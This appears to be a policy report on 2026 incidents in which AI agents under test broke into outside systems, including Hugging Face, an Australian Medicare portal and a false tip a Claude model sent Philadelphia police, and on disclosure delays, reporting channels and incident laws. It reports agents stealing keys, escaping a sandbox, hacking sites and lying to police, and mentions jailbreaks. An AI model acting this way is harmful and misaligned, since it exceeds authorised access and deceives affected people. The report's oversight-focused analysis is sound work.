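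On 19 July, the damage also came before the decision to stop the runs. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned test problem at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced later would have required a pause at 12:33, more than two hours before the theft of the keys. But the alert only showed odd activity on a shared server, and responders first had to find out which test was causing it. Control Room, which lists running jobs, should shorten that search.

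### Australia's Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew what had happened weeks before the affected organisation did. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

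Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament. The agent got into the site between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June. OpenAI's security team found the incident in a review of billions of past test and training runs and had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

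The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the delay at 84 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* repeats that figure. It is the number of days from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it.

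According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the Australian agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for a full account can spare the recipient a search based on wrong information, but this portal had a flaw that other people could also have used, and the portal stayed online until 6 p.m. on 15 September, 88 days after the agent got in. An early two-sentence email would have been enough for Services Australia to start checking.

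OpenAI had also shown in July that it could report a flaw within a day, when it told JFrog about the one in JFrog's server software. Software companies are used to receiving such reports, and telling a supplier about a bug is much less awkward than telling a government that your agent has broken into its website. Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's protocols were "not up to scratch here".

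OpenAI had sent the email to the Australian agency's public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 35 and a half hours after it arrived. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the inbox attracts hoaxes and that the agency could handle it better. On 15 September, after the weekend, staff confirmed the flaw, rated the impact "low" and, at 5:26 p.m., told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. They took the portal offline 34 minutes later.

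The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear for another four days, until 19 September, nine days after the email. An adviser to Gallagher had asked that afternoon whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that the team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. Doing that first is sensible for an ordinary software flaw, but this case involved an AI agent, and the people in the government who knew most about AI agents had no part in the first nine days.

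Sources differ on when Australian agencies first contacted OpenAI. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, says Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September. The tabled documents show that the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September and that Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. The later date probably refers to a call that officials had arranged for that day with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.

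The public learned of the breach by 24 September. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misbehaving models, along with six cases that did not include this one. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders follow a slower track, in which OpenAI aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The Australian agency was also reluctant to publicise the breach. On 18 September, McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing unless both sides consented.

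### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had already released to the public, used an online form to send the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing a person who matched the description. Anthropic was using the model in an automated process in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

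Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police had not known about it until then. Their website had classed the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Representatives of the company and the police met on 8 October, and both organisations published statements the next day.

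Anthropic said it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. This explains how the tip came to be submitted, but not why it took ten weeks to find. Neither The Pulse of NH nor Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports a reason for the nine days between discovery and notice. The full delay was 81 days, which the police described as a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip and called unacceptable.

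Anthropic ended the testing process when it discovered the false tip. The company was running the model itself, so it had little left to decide or do. But the process had remained in use for ten weeks after the tip, and other organisations were affected. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports Anthropic's statement that the tip was one of several unintended actions by its models, and that it had informed the White House and every organisation concerned.

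### Other disclosed cases

Public accounts of the remaining cases give far fewer dates. Anthropic reviewed records of its hacking tests and found that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a model it used only internally had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

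Google had a similar case in May, when a Gemini model being tested gained access to three companies' systems, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life. The article mentions the case only in passing, so the date needs better support. It also calls the incident the first of its kind, which may be wrong because Anthropic's breaches began in April. Meta has said that one of its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, but Axios gives no date.

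The Hugging Face break-in also affected other people. OpenAI said in late July that its agents had got into four accounts on four services and that it would notify the owners of those services directly. Some of them may therefore have waited more than two weeks to be told. Earlier, on 26 May, OpenAI's agents had used leaked passwords to create files on Hugging Face through other people's accounts. OpenAI described this 92 days later, in its August report, and said it had no evidence of a link with the July attack.

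In the table below, "discovery" means the day the developer learned what its model had done. "Unknown" means the accounts named here give no date, though the companies may well have one.

| Case | Model and setting | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI research model and a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Attribution, 7 days, before a 9-day clear-up |
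| Accounts on Hugging Face | OpenAI agents in separate research | 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | 26 August | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | Internal OpenAI agent under test | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Detection, 54 days |
| Philadelphia police | Claude Haiku 4.5, a public model in an automated test | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Detection, 72 days |
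| Three organisations | Two named Claude models and an internal one, under test | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| Three companies | Google's Gemini, under test | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown |
| Real systems, number unknown | Meta model before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late August | Unknown |
| RubyGems packages | OpenAI agents, according to researchers | 2026, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2026, day unknown | Unknown |

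### Where the time went

In the two cases where the developer had to find the incident on its own, detection took up most of the wait, 65% in Australia and 89% in Philadelphia. A notice deadline counted from the day of discovery could therefore have shortened only the smaller part of the wait. With a three-day deadline, Services Australia would have heard after 57 days and the Philadelphia police after 75. Whether any law required OpenAI or Anthropic to report at all is a separate question.

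Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed the intrusion before the developer did. It is a technology company that uses an AI system to sort its security alerts, and the agents took about 17,600 actions that the system could use as evidence. The operators of a statistics portal or a tip form that receives a few odd requests in the middle of the night have much less evidence. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police both depended on the developer to tell them, and attribution took no time in either case.

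OpenAI's detection time in the Medicare case reflects when it searched its records more than how well it monitors its models. It found the breach while searching old records because of the Hugging Face attack. A search in mid-August that finds a breach from mid-June gives a delay of about two months, however good the company's current monitoring is. The next such search may find even older cases and lengthen the average detection time, even if monitoring has improved in the meantime.

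The disclosed cases are also only those that somebody found and then chose or had to publish. A company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents, and longer delays, than one that doesn't. Only three cases have complete dates, so it would be a mistake to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, or to treat the absence of a dated case from xAI as a good sign. There is also no way to estimate how many organisations still don't know that an AI agent accessed their systems.

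None of the cases with complete dates involved a customer using a deployed model, so the delays could be quite different for models in public use. OpenAI expects fewer incidents with those. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, it found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each record OpenAI tested it on. These are the company's own results, on an attack it already knew about.

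In July OpenAI only had to search its own tests, and it still needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect them to the attack. Attribution would probably have been harder if a customer's agent had carried out the same attack, because the logs might have shown the customer's servers but no OpenAI address. Hugging Face would first have had to identify the customer, and then persuade it to say whose model the agent was using.

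## How outsiders reach the right people at a developer

Suppose a small firm discovers on a Saturday morning that an AI agent is deleting its customer records, and learns from the logs which developer's model the agent runs on. The firm must then find someone at the developer who can suspend the account running the agent that day.

Developers sort outside reports by subject. A flaw in the developer's website goes to its security team, and a jailbreak goes to the staff who maintain the model's safeguards. A report that a model is doing damage right now doesn't clearly belong to either team. The large developers publish many contact addresses, but few suit such a report, and none of those described below is an emergency telephone line.

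### What the five developers publish

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers report security flaws in the company's own systems through a web form, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days. Jailbreaks and other safety concerns go to a separate e-mail address, and the policy gives no response time for them. A copy of the policy on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the form, lists a different address for jailbreak reports. That copy may be out of date, but an outsider who finds it first can't tell which address staff still check.

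Anthropic has further channels for particular kinds of jailbreak. *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to an open form for universal jailbreaks (those that work across many harmful requests) that extract information about biological threats. Anthropic's paid programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepts researchers by application and grades their findings against an internal rubric.

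Under its disclosure policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels" that the policy doesn't name. Separately, OpenAI asks people to report security incidents immediately and with encryption, but gives no response time or staffing hours.

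OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* comes closest to covering the firm's problem. It accepts reports that one of OpenAI's agent products has taken a harmful action, provided that the harm is plausible and material. But the programme is designed to reward researchers. For example, a researcher who reports a hijacked agent must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, which a firm that has just lost its records cannot be expected to do.

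Google, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products and a form for legal complaints. Users who press the buttons get no acknowledgement, and Google warns that completing the form does not guarantee action. xAI directs reports about its models to a safety e-mail address.

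In the table, "unknown" means that the sources named here don't settle the point, so the developer may have made a promise elsewhere.

| Developer | Channel | What it accepts | Promised reply | Staffed at all hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security web form | Flaws in its own systems | Within 3 business days | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Safety e-mail address | Jailbreaks and other safety concerns | None stated | Round-the-clock monitoring of main jailbreak channels planned in June 2026 |
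| OpenAI | Security flaw reports | Flaws in its products and services | 3 business days, as a target | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Encrypted incident report | Security incidents | None stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by its agent products, among other things | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Feedback button and legal form | Complaints about individual responses | None; no guarantee of action | Unknown |
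| Meta | Security flaw programme | Software flaws, excluding jailbreaks | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Safety e-mail address | Problems with its models | Unknown | Unknown |

A developer's employees can have a much better route than outsiders. Anthropic gives its employees an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. Outsiders have forms, an e-mail address, bounties and what the company calls informal reporting through its contacts with researchers. Anthropic could let some outsiders trigger the emergency system too.

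### Knowing somebody inside

Informal reporting works for people who know whom to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to approach personal contacts on the relevant teams to get their findings noticed. Even then, Gleave's organisation found that developers listened but disputed how serious a finding was, set their own timetable for a fix and did not guarantee they would act.

Outsiders who have no contact at the developer can get worse results. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots of dangerous output, including partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon. He and Gleave reported in an article published in August 2026 that he received only an automated reply.

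This is two people's experience, and researchers who got a quick answer have less reason to write about it. Anthropic had an open form for reporting biological jailbreaks by March 2026, so the two overstate the problem when they argue that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning biological or chemical weapons. The xAI episode is still worrying, because xAI names that address as the right one and the report was about as serious as such reports get.

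Confidentiality agreements complicate reporting when a weakness affects several developers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bounty programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. A tester who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model may therefore be unsure whether the agreement allows them to warn the competitor. Anthropic does let researchers tell other affected companies about ordinary security flaws, and about jailbreaks in the unpaid programme it set up for Fable 5 after the June withdrawal.

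Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits also keeps developers quiet, since a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence. That is possible, but outsiders would see the same silence if too few people were reading the inbox.

Some researchers take their findings to the press. In August 2026 a group noticed that AI agents linked to OpenAI had been exchanging information through a German website for software developers since May, and gave Reuters an unpublished report. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't had the chance to review. A reporter's call probably reaches senior people faster than a web form, but the company can do little with it if the reporter doesn't share the evidence.

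Timing matters more when the activity may still be going on. On 23 September, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked the open-data site Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and further Australian government sites. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Transluce traced similar activity up to at least 16 September and possibly the 20th. If the later date is right, the agents were active three days before publication, and a phone call to OpenAI's duty staff might have stopped some of the activity.

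### One notice to seven companies

An outsider can also ask a coordinator to find the right contacts. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports of software flaws since 1988 and passed them to the affected companies. In 2025, two researchers each reported a jailbreak that worked on several chatbots, and CERT/CC handled both cases.

According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

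By then only DeepSeek had an official statement in the record, dated 21 days after the company was notified. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak and said it would keep improving its safeguards. The entries for the other six companies are marked "unknown", with a note that no statement had arrived.

The six may have done more than their entries suggest. In the same note, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) writes that various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services, but the record contains only one statement. Microsoft has no entry, even though its Copilot is listed as an affected product. The record is good evidence of when CERT/CC sent its notices, but not of how quickly vendors fixed their products.

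CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so seven weeks was a reasonable pace. The two researchers benefited from not having to find a contact at every company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued for more coordination of this kind, proposing shared infrastructure for distributing reports of AI flaws, a standard report format and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. In July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

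### Faults that can wait and harm that cannot

CERT/CC and the developers' security teams follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately.
2. The company reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The company prepares a fix while both sides keep the details secret.
4. They publish once the fix is out or an agreed period has passed.

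Disclosure periods can last weeks or months. Under its 2024 bounty programme rules, OpenAI aimed to let researchers publish within 90 days of a report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. It sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out.

Waiting for a fix is tolerable because an unexploited flaw does no harm, and secrecy makes it less likely that an attacker will learn of it. The average harm from an hour's delay is the probability that somebody is exploiting the flaw multiplied by the harm they would do in that hour. During an attack, that probability is 1. If it is otherwise 0.1%, to take an invented figure, one hour of delay during an attack does as much harm on average as 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, of delay at other times.

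A target of acknowledging reports within three business days is also unsuited to an attack. If Hugging Face had known on Saturday 11 July whose agents had just broken in, and had reported it through the ordinary route for security flaws, OpenAI could have acknowledged the report as late as Wednesday, two days after the attack ended, and still met its target.

Reports of flaws and reports of attacks in progress also need different evidence. Anthropic asks for the type and severity of a flaw, the steps to reproduce it and, where possible, scripts or recordings that prove it. A victim during an attack can offer the times of the agent's actions, the addresses they came from, a few lines from the logs and a phone number. That could be enough for a developer to find the account running the agent. Somebody on duty could then suspend it and investigate afterwards, as a bank blocks a card that a customer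 reports stolen.

An emergency line would attract hoaxes and people who want a competitor's account suspended, so the duty officer would have to check each caller's evidence against the developer's records before acting. Call volume would also be a problem, since a service with 300 million users would get 3,000 calls on a day when one user in 100,000 called. A developer could start by giving the number only to organisations it has already verified, such as cloud companies, national cybersecurity agencies and other developers' security teams. A small firm would still have no direct line, but it could ask its national agency to call.

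### What officials learned from rehearsals

Government agencies have also had to work out whom to call. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran its first exercise with AI companies at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts, including staff from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI system.

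Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the session helped the agency find out whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies do the same, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. This suggests that these contacts were not well established before. A list of names made in 2024 goes out of date as people change jobs, so a phone number for a duty post would last longer. The people who handle attacks on an AI company's systems may also have no authority over a model that is attacking somebody else.

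CISA later held a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* cover information sharing and response plans but include no target time for reaching anyone.

In RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers in a two-round crisis. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second round introduced an open-weight competitor with the same abilities and few safeguards, which took away the government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

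*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They also depended on what the developer chose to tell them and could not independently check how dangerous the model was. Officials who reach the right person at a developer may therefore still be unable to judge the answer they get. Participants wanted structured channels for getting information from developers, and the paper notes that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain it.

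These were discussions among officials who knew they were in an exercise. They are useful for finding gaps in a plan, but they don't measure how long a developer would take to answer a real call at night.

### How to measure response times

There appears to be no systematic public measurement of how quickly AI developers respond to urgent outside reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers' response speed as opaque to policymakers and the public, and want an independent body to publish the time to fix jailbreaks in each model. That would help with jailbreaks. Measuring the response to harm in progress takes a different test, which an independent auditor could run as follows:

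1. The developer's leadership agrees to a test period of several months but doesn't tell the staff on duty when the tests will come.
2. The auditor opens ordinary customer accounts and sets a harmless agent to work on the auditor's own servers, overwriting one dummy file every minute.
3. A person playing the victim reports the agent through a published channel, with only the evidence a real victim would have.
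4. The auditor records the time of the first automatic reply, the first human reply and the last overwritten file.

The last overwritten file shows when the agent stopped, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. The auditor should choose the hour, day and channel at random so that nights and weekends are fairly represented. Some reports should come from a researcher the developer knows and others from a stranger, with the same evidence in both. The difference in waiting times would show how much a personal contact shortens the wait.

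The results have to include reports that nobody answers. If a developer answers four reports out of ten, each within two hours, and ignores the rest, the average time to answer is at most two hours even though most reports got no answer. The auditor should therefore publish the share of agents stopped within one hour, within a day and not at all.

Even a perfect score would need careful reading. If a developer stops the agent within an hour in all of 30 tests, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from

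$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 9.5%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the developer would have to pass about 300 tests in a row.

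## Reporting deadlines and shared channels

A company whose systems are under attack from an AI agent has no right to a response from the agent's developer within a set time. But California, New York and the European Union have written rules requiring developers to report some incidents to government authorities, with fines for companies that don't.

### Who has to report what, and by when

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the enacted text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. An analysis for the California State Assembly instead described the 15 days as running from the incident itself, which would have been far stricter.

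In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline, while the legislature's version set 72 hours and also required developers to report threats they believed to be imminent, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the 72 hours but covers only incidents that have already occurred. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) therefore warns companies not to assume they can wait until an investigation ends.

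Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets time limits that depend on the kind of harm. Following the code is voluntary, since a developer may show that it complies with the Act in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The time limits also apply when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives an example involving damage to critical infrastructure.

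In the table, "unknown" again means that the sources named here don't settle the point.

| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | Time limit | Clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | In force |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Critical safety incident that puts life or limb in imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger | In force |
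| RAISE Act, New York | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | From 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act, urgent cases | As in California | As in California | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | In force |
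| EU code of practice | Serious incident | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's September 2026 targets | Misbehaviour by its models | The public | Reported as 6 and 12 business days | Unknown | Voluntary |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Findings about AI incidents | Affected parties, then the exchange | At once for affected parties; 4 business days for a confidential report; 30 days for an initial report | Unknown | Proposed |

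From the start of 2027, Illinois will have a law similar to California's but with independent audits added, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

OpenAI's targets amount to at least 8 and 16 calendar days, including weekends. They may not apply to the cases that matter most here, because incidents that affect outsiders follow OpenAI's slower track. The proposed exchange is more useful to a victim because its reported timetable puts affected parties before paperwork.

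### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

A deadline has no effect on an incident that doesn't qualify. The RAISE Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's categories are essentially the same:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
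- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law excludes falls in share value from the $1 billion.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED agrees in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

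That second reason looks weaker, because in New York's wording the exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls when they escaped their sandbox and took over administrator accounts, and that a model able to do this demonstrates a higher catastrophic risk. But the developer is the first to judge whether the category applies, and if it decides that it doesn't, it has nothing to report.

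The Medicare break-in, in which the agent retrieved non-public files from a statistics site, seems even further from the reporting threshold. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it would have made no difference in either case because it doesn't apply to a wider set of incidents.

The European code fits better because a serious cybersecurity breach is one of its categories. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether the code also covers an unreleased model that breaks into an Australian website.

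### The deadlines applied to two real cases

Suppose that both incidents had qualified under every rule, and that the exchange's clock started at discovery. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. The latest permitted dates would have been:

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
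| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 17 August |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, notice to affected parties | 20 July | 12 August |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, confidential report | 24 July | 18 August |
| What happened: notice to the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |

In the Hugging Face case, all of these dates fall after the attack had ended. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than any of the government deadlines required. The long delay was in working out whose agents had carried out the attack, and no reporting deadline applies to a developer that doesn't yet know its model is involved.

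OpenAI does worse in the Medicare case, where it would have missed all the deadlines. Even if it had met the American and European ones, the reports would have gone to officials in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, and nobody would have been required to tell Services Australia. Only the exchange would have warned the Australian agency sooner, by 29 days. Neither the deadlines nor the exchange would have shortened the nearly eight weeks it took OpenAI to find the break-in.

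A deadline that runs from discovery may even delay discovery, since a company that doesn't search its old test records has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and suggest infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting. Lawmakers could also set a deadline for reviewing test records. If OpenAI had been required to review the records of each test within, say, 14 days, it would have had until 2 July to find what its agent did on 18 June, though a hurried review might still have missed it.

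Developers of open-weight models face a different difficulty because they can't see what other people's copies do. Matias and Zhang want every company in the chain that deploys a model to have reporting duties. They mention University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that trained the model could be the last to learn of such a worm.

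### Why a report to a regulator is not an escalation

Reporting an incident to the state is nearly the opposite of escalating it, because the developer controls the model and the office that receives the report does not. A developer that knows enough to file a report also knows enough to stop the model. The report is useful for later oversight, and it may help an official see a pattern across several companies.

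Members of the public can file reports in both states, but the offices are required to review only the reports that developers send. They may choose to review the rest. If the small firm that is losing its customer records fills in New York's form on a Saturday, the law doesn't require anybody to read the form that weekend or pass it to the developer. The office may choose to forward reports to other parts of government.

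New York's office is also very new. In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a deputy director, with more to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the wider department were already working on the law, but the announcement doesn't mention overnight staffing.

The 24-hour rule comes closest to an emergency call, because the report goes to an authority with jurisdiction, such as a police force, which could at least warn a hospital. But the rule applies only when the danger comes from something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories of incident require that somebody has been hurt or that catastrophic harm has occurred, so the rule mainly helps prevent further harm.

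Two less noticeable parts of the RAISE Act may do more for escalation than the deadlines. A developer must publish a way for people to contact it when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also give the state a first, second and third contact for government inquiries. The state won't publish those names, so other developers and victims can't use the list. The law also doesn't require any of the three to have the power to suspend an account, or require one of them to answer the phone at night. New York could fix most of this without new legislation, since the office has the power to write detailed rules. It could ask for a duty telephone number and call it unannounced twice a year.

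The public will learn little about incidents from these reports. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests and will instead publish anonymous annual summaries, which won't show how long any one company took. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

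### What the developers tell each other

The main standing channel between developers belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that forum members signed in March 2025. The agreement began with a pilot among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not listed among the participants.

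The members share information about weaknesses, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at acting without supervision. A company that receives this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes.

This would have helped only a little in July. OpenAI could have told the other members how capable its research model had turned out to be. But the attack was on a platform that hosts models and data, which does not fit the definition of a threat well. Hugging Face was also not among the members in the pilot, so it could not use the Forum to send OpenAI's security team the server address and ask whose it was.

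The Forum's account of the agreement mentions neither an emergency contact list nor a duty to answer within a set time. The Forum describes information sharing as an ongoing exchange for learning and prevention, separate from incident response, which the affected developer leads. It says the agreement's first year brought concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no examples that an outsider could check. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how members use the agreement unclear.

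The safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start by early 2027 could set up a shared emergency contact and a duty to answer. Its reported tasks include rules for incident reports, but so far neither of these. The three companies could begin without others by exchanging phone numbers that somebody answers at all hours and agreeing to reply yes or no within an hour to any message containing a server address or an account name.

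### Antitrust and liability

Companies are careful about sharing information partly because competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. The Forum had to set up legal and technical arrangements to keep its exchange within antitrust rules and protect members' trade secrets.

The antitrust risk probably depends a good deal on what the companies tell each other. A warning such as "An agent using this address has been inside our customer's network since Tuesday" reveals almost nothing about prices or products. An agreement among three competitors to keep a certain kind of model off the market is much closer to what antitrust authorities look for. Antitrust is therefore a serious concern for joint pauses but a rather weak one for an emergency telephone list.

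Liability is harder to dismiss. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits, and advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report. New York's reporting deadline could have that effect. If a rival tells a developer that the developer's agent is attacking somebody, the message may contain enough facts for a "reasonable belief", and the developer then has 72 hours to report. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer not to receive such warnings.

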